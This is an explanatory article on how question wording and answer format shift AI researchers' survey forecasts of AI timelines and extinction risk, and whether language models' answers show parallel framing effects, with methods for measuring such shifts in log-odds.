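# Framing sensitivity of language models and human experts on AI risk questions

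## How experts and language models are asked, and what counts as a framing effect

A framing effect is a difference in answers caused by a question's wording or format while the thing asked about stays the same. The usual reference is *The framing of decisions and the psychology of choice*, a 1981 article by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. According to *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), the article's central idea is that equivalent descriptions can produce different judgments. For example, people may decide differently when told that a plan has a 60% chance of working than when told it has a 40% chance of failing.

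Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers' answers about the future of AI depend heavily on how they are asked. In 2023 they gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047, but gave the same chance that machines could do every occupation by 2116. People now ask large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, the same kinds of questions about timelines and catastrophe, and the models' answers also change with the wording. Kauk (2026) notes in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that researchers have already used model answers in place of human respondents' answers. Whether a model can stand in for an expert on AI risk depends partly on whether, and by how much, a rewording that changes the experts' answers also changes the model's.

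### Who answers the expert survey

Most of the expert evidence comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research group AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022 and 2023. (AI Impacts also ran a 2024 round but had not released its results as of October 2025.) Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) report the 2022 and 2023 rounds in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. For the 2023 round, they collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 in one of six leading venues (the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the journal JMLR). They found 20,066 email addresses, of which 18,459 worked. Of the people contacted, 2,778 (15%) answered at least one question, and 95% of those respondents finished the survey.

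The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that the team first tried the survey on two random groups of 1,003 addresses, one with payment and one without, before deciding to offer everyone $50. These measures reduce but cannot remove the chance that only worried researchers took part. Grace and colleagues looked up public details of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents and found that people in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women 66% as common. However, AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025) on the survey's methods reports that respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impacts of very advanced AI put a median probability of 5% on extinction or a similar disaster, the same as the whole sample, so a committed minority probably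 did not produce that median.

Who chose to answer matters less in a study of wording, because respondents are randomly assigned a version of each question, so the groups that see different versions differ only by chance. With low participation, it remains unclear whether the researchers who ignored the invitation would have reacted to the wording in the same way, but this is a narrower concern than whether they hold the same opinions.

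The survey randomly varied which questions respondents got and how those questions were asked. For questions about timing, half of the respondents gave the probability of reaching a milestone by stated years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead (the fixed-years format). The other half gave the years by which a milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible (the fixed-probabilities format). Each person kept the same format throughout to avoid confusion. The survey asked some respondents about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and received 1,714 usable answers. Another 774 respondents answered a question about full automation of labor (FAOL), the point at which people could build machines to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Each respondent also got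 one of three randomly assigned wordings of a question about human extinction.

Grace and colleagues calculate dates such as 2047 from the survey answers, so a reported date may not be a year that any respondent gave. Each answer about timing consists of three pairs of a year and a probability. They fit a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three pairs, average the curves, and take the year when the average reaches 50%. The average includes answers from both question formats, so the headline date doesn't show any gap between them.

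Grace and colleagues stress that these respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting. They also count the survey's framing effects as evidence against the accuracy of the forecasts.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple computing units joined by connections of varying strength. Developers run it on a very large number of examples instead of writing rules for it, and an algorithm adjusts the connections whenever the output is wrong, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains. In the first stage, pre-training, the examples are text from web pages, books and articles, and the task is to predict the next token (a word or part of one).

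After pre-training, the first pass over text, a model can continue text but has had no particular training in answering questions. Developers add that in post-training, the later stages that shape how it answers. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes a common method. People rank alternative outputs of the model, a second model learns to predict those rankings and turns them into a score, and developers then train the language model further to produce text that scores well. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, when "reasoning" models write out intermediate steps before they answer.

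A model's stated probability of catastrophe can reflect both what people have written about AI risk and what developers and raters rewarded. Kauk draws the same conclusion and adds that the training text may include published expert polls.

The text that a user sends is the prompt. From it the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. If z<sub>i</sub> is the score of token i, its probability is

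p<sub>i</sub> = exp(z<sub>i</sub> / T) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(z<sub>j</sub> / T),

where T is a setting known as the temperature. The software then draws one token at random, with likelier tokens drawn more often, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Suppose that a model has reached the point of writing its probability of extinction, and that "5%" and "10%" have chances of 45% and 40%. One run will print the lower figure and the next may print double, though nobody has touched the prompt.

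Lowering the temperature makes a model choose the most likely token more often. At zero it should always choose that token, and *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes the output as deterministic at least in theory. In practice the output often varies. Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent one model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts, as he reports in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

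He traced the cause to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total slightly. A server processes requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order of addition. The resulting tiny difference can change which token the model picks when two are nearly tied. When He's team rewrote the software so that batch size no longer mattered, all 1,000 texts came out identical.

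How much this matters depends on the model and the question. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that at temperature zero, GPT-4o mini, an older small model, gave different outputs about a quarter of the time, and Llama 3.1 8B less than a tenth of the time. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that such numerical noise had a negligible effect on tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 and a significant effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8. Short answers were also affected less, because they contain fewer tokens that could change. An answer that is only a percentage should therefore be fairly stable, though a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before giving it.

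In November 2026, Kauk sent 241 models from 33 developers the 2023 survey's general extinction question, word for word. The question was how likely it is that progress in AI will lead to human extinction or to a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Each model answered five times at each of its reasoning settings, without web access. Collecting the answers took 3,330 calls and cost about US$35.

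The researchers and the models got the same question word for word, but in different contexts. The researchers answered it in a survey of about 15 minutes, after questions on other topics. The models got it in a single message, along with requests for a 90% interval, a short explanation and a choice among four causes of catastrophe, each with examples such as bioterrorism or AI systems that deceive their makers. These examples could plausibly raise or lower an estimate, but Kauk tested only one prompt, so the size of any effect is unknown.

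### Framing effects, changed questions and run-to-run variation

The two formats of the timing question produced a framing effect. In 2023, researchers who were asked for the probability of HLMI by stated years placed a 50% chance 34 years away, while those who were asked for the years matching stated probabilities placed it 17 years away. Both formats concern the same milestone, and a person with settled beliefs could answer either without contradiction, so the gap comes from the format.

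A changed question is a rewording that alters what is asked, so a different answer can be reasonable. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) adapted the survey's extinction question for the audience of an event at Harvard University and added a parenthesis with the word "unimpeded". The natural reading is that respondents should disregard regulation and other constraints on AI. Someone who expects strong constraints could consistently give a low probability without the parenthesis and a high one with it. The audience's mean answer before the event was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the AI researchers. We can't tell how much of that gap the added word explains, because the audience had also chosen to attend an event about AI risk, picked from ranges instead of typing a number, and answered more than two years later.

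The same rule applies to models. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) argues that if a reader might legitimately take two paraphrases to mean different things, different answers to them are not evidence of failure. It is sometimes hard to tell whether two questions mean the same thing. Grace and colleagues call the gap between HLMI and FAOL forecasts a framing effect only "insofar as" the two terms refer to the same event, and they leave open whether respondents saw it that way.

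Run-to-run variation means differences between a model's answers to an identical prompt. Kauk's data give a sense of its size for the extinction question. Kauk computed the share of the variation in answers that comes from lasting differences between models and settings, as opposed to differences between repeats. For a single run that share was 0.54, so almost half of the variation would have changed on asking again. Averaging five runs raises it to 0.85, which follows from the standard formula for averaging k repeats:

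k × 0.54 / (1 + (k − 1) × 0.54), with k = 5.

The models' averages are close together, so a reliability of 0.54 implies that a single answer differs from the same model's long-run average by very roughly 4 percentage points, which is a lot when the typical answer is 10%. A researcher who asked a model once in each of two wordings and got 6% and 10% would have learned almost nothing about the effect of wording. The figure reflects slightly more than run-to-run variation, because Kauk shuffled the order of the four causes on every call.

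Studies of models often use a broader term, prompt sensitivity, for any change in a model's answer that follows a change in its input text, whether or not the meaning changed. *DeFrame* (2026) treats the framing effect as one prominent case of it. A high prompt sensitivity score can include framing effects, reasonable reactions to changed questions and, unless the experimenters repeated each prompt, noise. Zhang and colleagues, who study medical, financial and similar advice rather than AI risk, measured the noise by running each version of a prompt three times. A model's recommendations disagreed in 34% of comparisons between gain and loss wordings and in 7% of comparisons between repeats of the same wording, so only the excess over 7% can count as an effect of wording.

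The expert survey has no such baseline. AI Impacts asked each researcher each question once, so nobody knows how much the same person's answer would change if they were asked again a week later.

### Why people answer in groups and models can answer everything

People who are asked both versions of a question remember their first answer, notice that the questions are similar, and may adjust their second answer to match. AI Impacts therefore gives each version to different people, which means that chance differences between the groups affect each comparison. Answers to the general extinction question have a standard deviation of 23 percentage points, so even if the wording had no effect, the means of a group of 1,321 and a group of 655 would typically differ by about one point.

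A model can answer every version without this problem if each prompt starts a new conversation, because nothing carries over from the previous call. Zhang and colleagues sent every query separately so that the gain and loss versions never appeared together. The same model can serve as its own control, and each query can be repeated enough times to average away most of the noise. This advantage disappears within a single conversation, since the earlier question and answer become part of the next prompt.

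The two designs measure slightly different things. Comparing groups of researchers shows how a wording changes their average answer, but not how many individuals would change theirs. If half would go up and half down by the same amount, the average would not change. Testing models shows the shift in each one. Comparing these results with those for researchers requires first averaging the shifts across many models, which loses detail.

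Sample size also means something different for models than for human experts. Running one model a thousand times measures that model's answers very precisely, but it still samples only one respondent. Even 241 models give fewer independent answers than 241 people, because developers train on overlapping text and use similar methods. The middle 90% of Kauk's models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, while the middle 90% of the researchers answered between 0% and 70%.

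The researchers also answered in October 2023 and Kauk's models in November 2026, after three years of fast progress in AI, so a difference in level between them could come from the date as well as the kind of respondent. Comparing how much each group's answers shift between wordings is safer, since each group answered both wordings in the same period.

### Four tests of a parallel response

Experts and models respond in parallel to a change of wording if their answers move in the same direction, by a similar amount and under the same conditions, and if the same harmless changes leave both sets of answers unchanged.

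When a change in wording shifts both the experts' and the models' answers, the shifts would go in the same direction about half the time even if their causes were unrelated. A match on one wording is therefore weak evidence of a shared cause, while matches on ten wordings would be much stronger evidence.

Testing whether experts and models shift by a similar amount is more demanding than testing whether they shift in the same direction. A rewording that takes the experts from 5% to 10% and the models from 5% to 5.5% moves both upwards, but a forecaster who used the models' shift to correct for the experts' sensitivity would correct far too little. Comparing amounts also requires error margins for both groups, because two estimates can look alike when neither is precise.

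Conditions are the circumstances in which an effect appears. Experts gave later dates in the fixed-years format than in the fixed-probabilities format in 2016, 2022 and 2023, so the effect is not limited to one survey year or sample. A parallel effect in models should also persist from one model generation to the next. If an effect appears in experts only for remote or unlikely events, it should also weaken in models when the event is likely.

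The last test is meant to detect a model that reacts to any change in wording. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research. Half of the respondents saw four examples of such research, and the other half also saw a fifth, about bias in AI. The addition did not affect the results. If a model's answer changed sharply after the same addition, the model would be less steady than the experts, and its agreement with them on other wordings might result from that unsteadiness.

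Many comparisons can't be made because researchers have tested only the experts or only the models. This missing data is not evidence that experts and models differ.

### Measuring a shift in log-odds

Judging the size of a framing effect requires a common scale, and percentage points work poorly for small probabilities. A rise from 1% to 6% is five points, the same as a rise from 50% to 55%, but it makes the event six times as likely rather than only a tenth more likely.

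Measuring shifts in log-odds deals with this problem. The odds of an event with probability p are p / (1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. The size of a shift is the log-odds after it minus the log-odds before it. At 5%, the odds are 0.05 / 0.95, or 1 to 19, and the log-odds are −2.94. At 10%, the odds are 1 to 9 and the log-odds are −2.20. Moving from 5% to 10% is therefore a shift of about 0.75.

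| Change in the answer | Percentage points | Shift in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 1% | 0.9 | 2.31 |
| 1% to 2% | 1 | 0.70 |
| 5% to 10% | 5 | 0.75 |
| 50% to 55% | 5 | 0.20 |
| 90% to 95% | 5 | 0.75 |

The scale is symmetrical, so a change from a 5% to a 10% chance of extinction is the same size as a change from a 95% to a 90% chance of avoiding it. This is useful when one wording asks about the chance of a disaster and another asks about the chance of avoiding it.

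Kauk reports results as odds ratios, and the logarithm of an odds ratio is a shift in log-odds. Raising reasoning effort from medium to maximum gave an odds ratio of 1.07, a shift of 0.07 that chance could explain. The typical estimate rose from 7.0% for the cheapest models to 13.2% for the most expensive, a shift of 0.70. A wording that shifted a model's estimate by 0.75 would therefore have about as large an effect as switching from the cheapest models to the most expensive.

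An answer of 0% or 100% has no finite log-odds, and some researchers did answer 0%, so in practice the shift has to be calculated from group medians or means. People also tend to give round numbers. The medians for the survey's three extinction wordings in 2023 were all 5% or 10%, so comparing any two of them shows either no shift or a shift of 0.75.

The choice between median and mean can matter more than the wording of the question. On the general extinction question, the researchers' median was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, a gap of 1.30 in log-odds, because a minority gave very high answers. The models' median was 10.0% and their mean was 10.2%, so their estimate is higher than the researchers' when comparing medians but lower when comparing means.

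Answers given as dates need a different measure. One option is the ratio of waiting times, which is 34 to 17 years, or a factor of two, for the two formats of the HLMI question. The other is to read from each group's curve the probability of reaching the milestone by a fixed year, then take the difference in log-odds.

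## All tasks or all occupations: the gap in expert timelines

AI researchers' forecasts depend much more on whether the question asks about tasks or occupations than on the answer format. In 2023, they forecast a 50% chance of AI handling all tasks (HLMI) within 24 years and all occupations (FAOL) within 93 years. The second period is nearly four times as long as the first, whereas switching the answer format changes the forecast period by a factor of two.

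Grace and colleagues defined the two milestones in nearly the same words, apart from "task" and "occupation". The FAOL definition has an extra step, since it first sets out when a single occupation counts as fully automatable and then requires this of every occupation. In both definitions, they told respondents to ignore cases where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption."

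| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

Between 2022 and 2023, the date by which experts forecast a 50% chance moved 13 years earlier for HLMI and 48 years earlier for FAOL. Grace and colleagues found that both shifts were unlikely to be due to chance. The gap between HLMI and FAOL is narrower at low probabilities. In 2023, the combined forecasts reached a 10% chance in 2027 for HLMI and 2037 for FAOL.

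### Why the order is puzzling

Surgery is an occupation, but it is also a task, if a complicated one. If every occupation is a task in this sense, then machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people also do every occupation better and more cheaply. HLMI then implies FAOL, and for any year t

P(FAOL by t) ≥ P(HLMI by t).

FAOL could come before machines can do every task, because many tasks, such as packing one's own suitcase, aren't part of any occupation, but it could not come after. Yet in all three surveys, the researchers forecast that FAOL would come later.

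One objection to the argument is that an occupation is a bundle of tasks, not one big task. Machines might then be able to do every task in the bundle but not the job, because nobody had built a system that combines them. But surgeons also coordinate operations, and that seems to count as a task too. Even if the objection holds, Grace and colleagues argue, HLMI would suggest that FAOL was close. The order of the forecasts is even stranger given that the FAOL definition requires only that machines "could be built" for each occupation, which is if anything a weaker condition than machines that can already do the work.

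Each researcher saw only one of the questions, so the conflict is between two random samples of the same population, and no individual contradicted themselves. Grace and colleagues write that they do not know what accounts for the gap, and they have become more careful about naming it. A heading in their January 2024 preprint called it a framing effect, while the heading in the 2025 journal version refers only to differences.

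### Did the curve-fitting create the gap?

AI Impacts never asked anyone about 2116. In the fixed-years format its furthest question about FAOL looked 50 years ahead, so any later date from that half of the sample comes from the fitted curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, went back to the 2023 answers as respondents had typed them. These are the medians:

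| What respondents gave | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | not asked |
| Chance within 50 years | not asked | 10% |
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |

The gap appears in the raw answers, before any curve fitting. Both groups gave a probability for 20 years ahead, and the median was 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL, a difference of 3.0 in log-odds. The means were 34.7% and 12.3%, a difference of 1.3. In the other format, respondents gave years instead of probabilities, and they put an even chance of FAOL 50 years later than an even chance of HLMI.

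Curve fitting affects how large the gap looks. For a respondent who gave the three FAOL medians of 0%, 2% and 10%, a fitted gamma curve reaches 50% after roughly 155 years, around 2180, which is about three times as far ahead as the latest year in the question. Answers of 1%, 3% and 15% would make that date about three decades earlier. The curve must also approach 100% eventually, so the method cannot represent the view that full automation may never happen.

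This sensitivity may be why the FAOL date went from 2136 to 2164 and then to 2116, while the HLMI date hardly changed between 2016 and 2022. The direction of the gap is therefore much more reliable than its size. If a difference came only from extrapolation, it would be a fault in the analysis rather than a framing effect or the result of a changed question.

### Differences between the two questions

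Only the HLMI group read an instruction to assume that human scientific activity continues "without major negative disruption". This is a real change in what the question asks. A researcher who expects a war to halt research could reasonably give FAOL the lower probability. The trouble is how likely the disruption would have to be. If HLMI implies FAOL, then

P(FAOL by t) ≥ P(no disruption by t) × P(HLMI by t, given no disruption).

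With the 20-year medians, the chance of no disruption can be at most 2/30, or about 7%. With the means, it can be at most 12.3/34.7, or about 35%. These figures are rough, because medians and means from different people don't multiply exactly. They suggest that for the instruction to explain the whole gap, researchers would have to expect at least a 65% chance of a research-stopping disaster within 20 years. The median respondent in the same survey gave a 5% chance of human extinction or similar disempowerment from AI. Lesser disasters are more likely, but hardly likely enough to reach 65%, so the instruction probably explains a small part of the gap.

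The questions that came before FAOL look more important. Respondents first estimated when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would become fully automatable. They then thought of an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable and estimated a date for it too. A respondent who has just written "80 years" for that occupation can hardly write "20 years" for all occupations. Grace and colleagues don't describe a similar step for HLMI, such as naming the hardest task.

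Survey designers sometimes order questions so that the early ones prepare people for later ones. In the survey behind *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), AI and robotics experts sorted occupations by risk of automation. The clearest cases came first, partly to prepare respondents for the harder ones.

If the warm-up questions produced the gap, it is a framing effect, because they change what respondents think about but not the milestone itself. Even then, the FAOL answers would not necessarily be the distorted ones, since people who have just searched for the hardest case may have thought about the question more carefully. Asking some researchers about FAOL without the warm-up would test whether it produced the gap, but everyone who answered about FAOL got the occupations first. AI Impacts has also kept its wording almost identical from year to year, which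 helps with tracking trends but means that three surveys have found the gap without separating its possible causes.

### Misreadings of "automation" and "task"

"Full automation of labor" (FAOL) sounds like a world in which people have lost their jobs, so respondents may have estimated when that would happen, despite the instruction to think about feasibility. Even careful readers make this mistake. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes the FAOL estimate as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, although the survey's definition excludes deployment. A researcher halfway through a 15-minute survey could easily misread the question in the same way.

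This would also be a framing effect, since both groups read the same instruction and one label made it easier to forget. But if this were the complete explanation, the typed answers would imply that researchers expect employers to keep hiring people for about 50 years after machines can do every job better and more cheaply. Law and custom might delay the change that long in some professions, but such a long delay seems unlikely across all of them.

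The other group may have read "task" too narrowly. A task can be a bounded piece of work with a clear end, and many of the survey's 39 narrower milestones were of this kind, including folding laundry, transcribing speech and writing simple Python code. Each respondent forecast four of the milestones, and overall they gave all but six of the 39 at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years. Someone who took "every task" to mean all bounded work of this kind would expect HLMI fairly soon, but might expect jobs with vague and shifting responsibilities to take far longer.

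Others may have pictured only mental work. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* defines HLMI as AI that is better than humans at every *cognitive* task, and the forecasters in its open survey gave a median of 2030. They are a self-selected group, so their date isn't comparable with 2047, but the definition shows that the narrower meaning is in use. By contrast, every respondent to the FAOL questions saw surgeons and truck drivers mentioned.

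On either reading, HLMI is an easier milestone than FAOL, and the gap comes from a change in the question. This is less clear than with the disruption instruction, because "every task" literally includes surgery. Still, a reasonable person could read "task" more narrowly, whereas nobody could reasonably read "not adoption" as adoption.

Research on employment gives some reason to think that the HLMI group wasn't thinking through whole jobs. According to *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026), Frey and Osborne had experts rate 702 US occupations as wholes, and put 47% of them at high risk of automation. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn then looked at the separate tasks within jobs, and the high-risk share fell to 9–14% across the rich countries of the OECD. Thinking about tasks made automation look harder in that research, because most jobs included something that machines did badly.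 In the AI Impacts survey, however, the "task" wording is associated with earlier dates. The employment studies measure a share of jobs and the survey measures a date, so the contrast is only suggestive.

When Adamczewski plotted each person's fitted probability of FAOL by 2080 and by 2100, he found one large cluster near zero and another near certainty. The HLMI answers did not split as sharply. This pattern would appear if two groups of researchers read the FAOL question differently, but it would also appear if they read it the same way and disagreed.

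The most likely main causes of the gap seem to be the warm-up questions and the narrow reading of "task", with adoption contributing somewhat. The warm-up questions would produce a framing effect, whereas the narrow reading would mean that respondents were answering a different question. The existing data can't show which kind of gap this is.

### Pooling the two dates

Adamczewski treats the two questions as versions of one question and combines the answers. He resampled the smaller FAOL group so that both wordings had equal weight, gave each person a curve that passes exactly through their three answers, and took the median of the curves, whereas Grace and colleagues had taken the mean. The result is a 20% chance that automating all tasks or occupations will be feasible by 2048, a 50% chance by 2073 and an 80% chance by 2103. Respondents still disagreed very widely, with the middle half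 ranging from 1% to 60% for 2048.

His main argument is that when the survey gives two dates, readers pick one, and nearly always the same one. He checked 20 works that cite the 2023 results. Of the seven that gave either date, six gave only HLMI and one gave both. He also points out that Grace and colleagues already merge the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers despite the large gap between them, so keeping tasks and occupations apart is a little inconsistent.

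The pooled date of 2073 makes sense if the gap is a framing effect, because both wordings then measure the same belief imperfectly. If the wordings ask about different things, 2073 isn't a forecast of either. Weighting the two questions equally is also a choice, and a third wording would presumably have moved the date again. Adamczewski reports only moderate confidence that merging the two questions is an improvement.

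Grace and colleagues also asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they started working in it, and projected that rate forward. The median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL, which slightly favours the earlier date. However, each projection covers only one research area, and researchers who are optimistic about their own area may not be optimistic about every job.

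### A newer forecast about occupations

A 2026 panel shows that forecasts about occupations don't always fall in the next century. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a regular panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, along with superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records). In April and May 2026 the institute asked them about artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor.

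The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100 and, assuming it did, a median year of 2050. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

These years assume that AGI arrives this century, so they aren't directly comparable with 2116. Even a panel that thought AGI unlikely before 2100 would have had to name an earlier year. An overall chance of 50% corresponds to 62.5% on the experts' conditional scale (0.5 / 0.8), midway between their 50% point in 2050 and their 75% point in 2065, so the unconditional date is about 2057. The experts' 80% chance of arrival this century is also higher than the 2023 curve for FAOL, which was still below 50% in 2100.

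Other differences remain, and they pull in both directions:

- Leaving out physical work, allowing failure on a tenth of the tasks and accepting a higher cost than human labor all make the milestone easier than FAOL.
- Beating a 90th-percentile professional is a higher bar than beating human workers, and commercial availability brings back some of the adoption that AI Impacts excluded.
- The institute asked when more than half of the panelists would *agree* that AGI exists, which could be years after it does.
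- The panelists are different people from the AI Impacts respondents, and they answered two and a half years later.

The result fits the idea that physical work accounts for much of the gap between HLMI and FAOL, but there are too many differences to establish this.

All of these dates may also be too late. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it most and AI experts less so. The 2023 dates are also no longer the latest in their series. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which has "sooner than we thought" in its title, reports the fourth survey, run in 2024. A newer round with the same questions can update the dates, but it can't explain the gap between them.

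### GPT-4's implied date for superhuman AI

*Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024), one of the six works that cited only the HLMI date, estimated the implicit timeline for superhuman AI in GPT-4, then a leading model. When asked directly, GPT-4 had mostly responded with an apology for being unable to predict, sometimes followed by a range as wide as 2040 to 2100.

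Zhu and Griffiths used a method that psychologists had developed for people. They told GPT-4 that it was an expert at predicting future events, then asked when AI might "surpass human capabilities in all areas" if it reaches human-level intelligence by year T. GPT-4 had to reply with a single year. The software then picked a new T at random between 2024 and that year and asked again. For example, with T = 2100 the reply might be 2120, and the next T might be 2060. They ran 100 chains of 12 questions each, starting from a maximum year of 2200. The answers settled after about five rounds, and the median was 2042.

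The reasoning behind the method is Bayesian. Suppose GPT-4 has a prior belief p(h) about the year h of superhuman AI and combines it correctly with what T reveals about h. Alternately drawing h given T and T given h is then a standard way to sample from their joint distribution. After enough rounds, the h values follow p(h), whatever the starting value. Zhu and Griffiths first tried the method on quantities with known human priors, such as lifespans and film revenues, and GPT-4's most common answers matched people's.

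No such check was possible for superhuman AI, and a model with no belief about dates could have given the same result. If a model always answers L years after the T it receives, and m is the long-run average of its answers in years after 2024, then the next T falls on average m/2 years after 2024 and the next answer L years after that. So m = m/2 + L, which gives m = 2L. The median is only slightly lower, so a model that always answered "nine or ten years later" would produce a median of about 2042. Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge that the method assumes roughly Bayesian behaviour from the model.

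GPT-4's estimate of 2042 is now of historical interest, and it can't be used to measure sensitivity to wording because the model saw only one wording. The prompt's phrase "all areas" doesn't specify tasks or occupations, and the prompt doesn't mention cost. In a footnote, Zhu and Griffiths compare the estimate with the experts' 2047 date for tasks, which is five years later, rather than their 2116 date for occupations, which is 74 years later.

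### What a test on current models could show

There appears to be no published test in which the same model answers both the HLMI and the FAOL question, so it is not known whether models, like researchers, predict later dates for the automation of all occupations than for the automation of all tasks.

Such a test would require few resources, and it could distinguish between explanations that the expert data cannot. The experimenter would ask each question several times, each time in a new conversation. The simplest comparison is the probability for 20 years ahead, where the expert gap in log-odds was 3.0 by medians and 1.3 by means. Each explanation implies a different result when the experimenter changes one thing.

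| Explanation | Kind of gap | Change to the prompt | Result if it is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disruption instruction | Changed question | Put it before both definitions | The gap closes |
| Occupations asked first | Framing effect | Ask about FAOL with no warm-up | FAOL moves earlier |
| Adoption read into "automation" | Framing effect | Ask for feasibility and adoption separately | The feasibility dates agree |
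| Narrow or non-physical "task" | Changed question | State that physical work and whole jobs count as tasks | HLMI moves later |
| Extrapolated curves | Neither | Compare chances for the same year | The gap closes |

The effects of the warm-up and the reading of "task" are the hardest pair to separate in the expert data, but they can be separated here. Removing the warm-up should move the FAOL estimate towards the HLMI estimate, while spelling out "task" should move the HLMI estimate towards the FAOL estimate. If both shifts occur, both causes contribute to the gap, and the sizes of the shifts show how much each contributes.

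We can roughly guess the size of the disruption instruction's effect. The models in Kauk's study typically gave a 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment from AI. If a model gave the same probability for disruption and 30% for HLMI, it should give at least 27% for FAOL, a shift of no more than 0.15. A model that gave disruption a higher probability because wars or pandemics might stop research would show a larger shift. An experimenter could ask the model for its probability of disruption and check whether the gap matches.

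A model can also answer both questions in one conversation, which AI Impacts has avoided with people. If a model puts FAOL decades later in separate conversations, but no later when given both definitions together, it can evidently infer that one implies the other but fails to use this when given only one. If the gap remains when the definitions appear together, the model's explanation should show which difference between them it is relying on. That explanation may not describe what produced the number, so the changes to the prompt are better evidence.

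A wide gap under the original wording would be weak evidence for any of the five explanations, since a model may be repeating published dates from its training data. This is less likely with the modified prompts, because no survey has published dates for FAOL without a warm-up or for HLMI with whole jobs spelled out as tasks.

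## Asking for a year, a probability or other experts' views

Changing the answer format leaves the milestone the same, so the question is still about the same subject. The HLMI and FAOL questions, by contrast, may differ in subject as well as wording.

A researcher gives three probabilities in the fixed-years format, or three waiting times in the fixed-probabilities format. Both sets of answers are points on the same curve, which shows how the probability of having reached the milestone rises with time.

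### Fitting a curve to three answers

The gamma distribution that Grace and colleagues fit to each person's three points depends on two numbers, a shape k and a scale θ. The probability of reaching the milestone within t years is

F(t) = (1 / Γ(k)) ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>t/θ</sup> x<sup>k−1</sup> e<sup>−x</sup> dx,

where Γ(k) is a constant that makes the curve approach 100%. The scale stretches the curve along the time axis, so doubling θ doubles every waiting time. The shape governs how the chance of arrival changes. With k = 1, a milestone that hasn't arrived yet is equally likely to arrive in any year, and with a higher k it is unlikely at first and becomes more likely later.

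A curve with two adjustable numbers usually can't pass through three points. The standard solution is to choose the k and θ that minimize the sum of the squared gaps between the curve and the stated probabilities. The median HLMI answers in the fixed-probabilities format were 5, 20 and 50 years for chances of 10%, 50% and 90%. A curve with k = 1.5 and θ = 17 gives 10%, 50% and 88% at those times.

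In the fixed-years format, the median answers were 10%, 30% and 50% for 10, 20 and 40 years. A curve with the same shape and θ = 32 gives 11%, 26% and 52%. It doesn't reach 90% for about a century, but nobody in that group gave answers for dates more than 40 years away, so the upper half of the curve comes from the formula. The 50% point is more reliable because it falls within the period the question covered.

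### Even odds in 17 years or in 34

The fixed-probabilities group gave even odds of HLMI at 17 years, so it should give more than 50% at 20 years, since the probability of having reached a milestone can't fall over time. The fixed-years group's curve doesn't reach 50% until 34 years. If both curves had the shape of 1.5 used above, they would give about 57% and 29% at 20 years, a shift of 1.2 in log-odds.

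The two groups' medians conflict even without fitted curves. At least half of the fixed-probabilities group gave HLMI an even chance of arriving in 20 years or less, which implies a probability of at least 50% at 20 years. At least half of the fixed-years group gave 30% or less for the same date. Measured by these medians, the shift is 0.85, slightly more than the shift from 5% to 10%.

The gap also appears at the low end of the typed answers, where the median respondent put a 10% chance 5 years away in one format and 10 years away in the other. The change in format seems to have roughly doubled the whole timescale, not just the middle.

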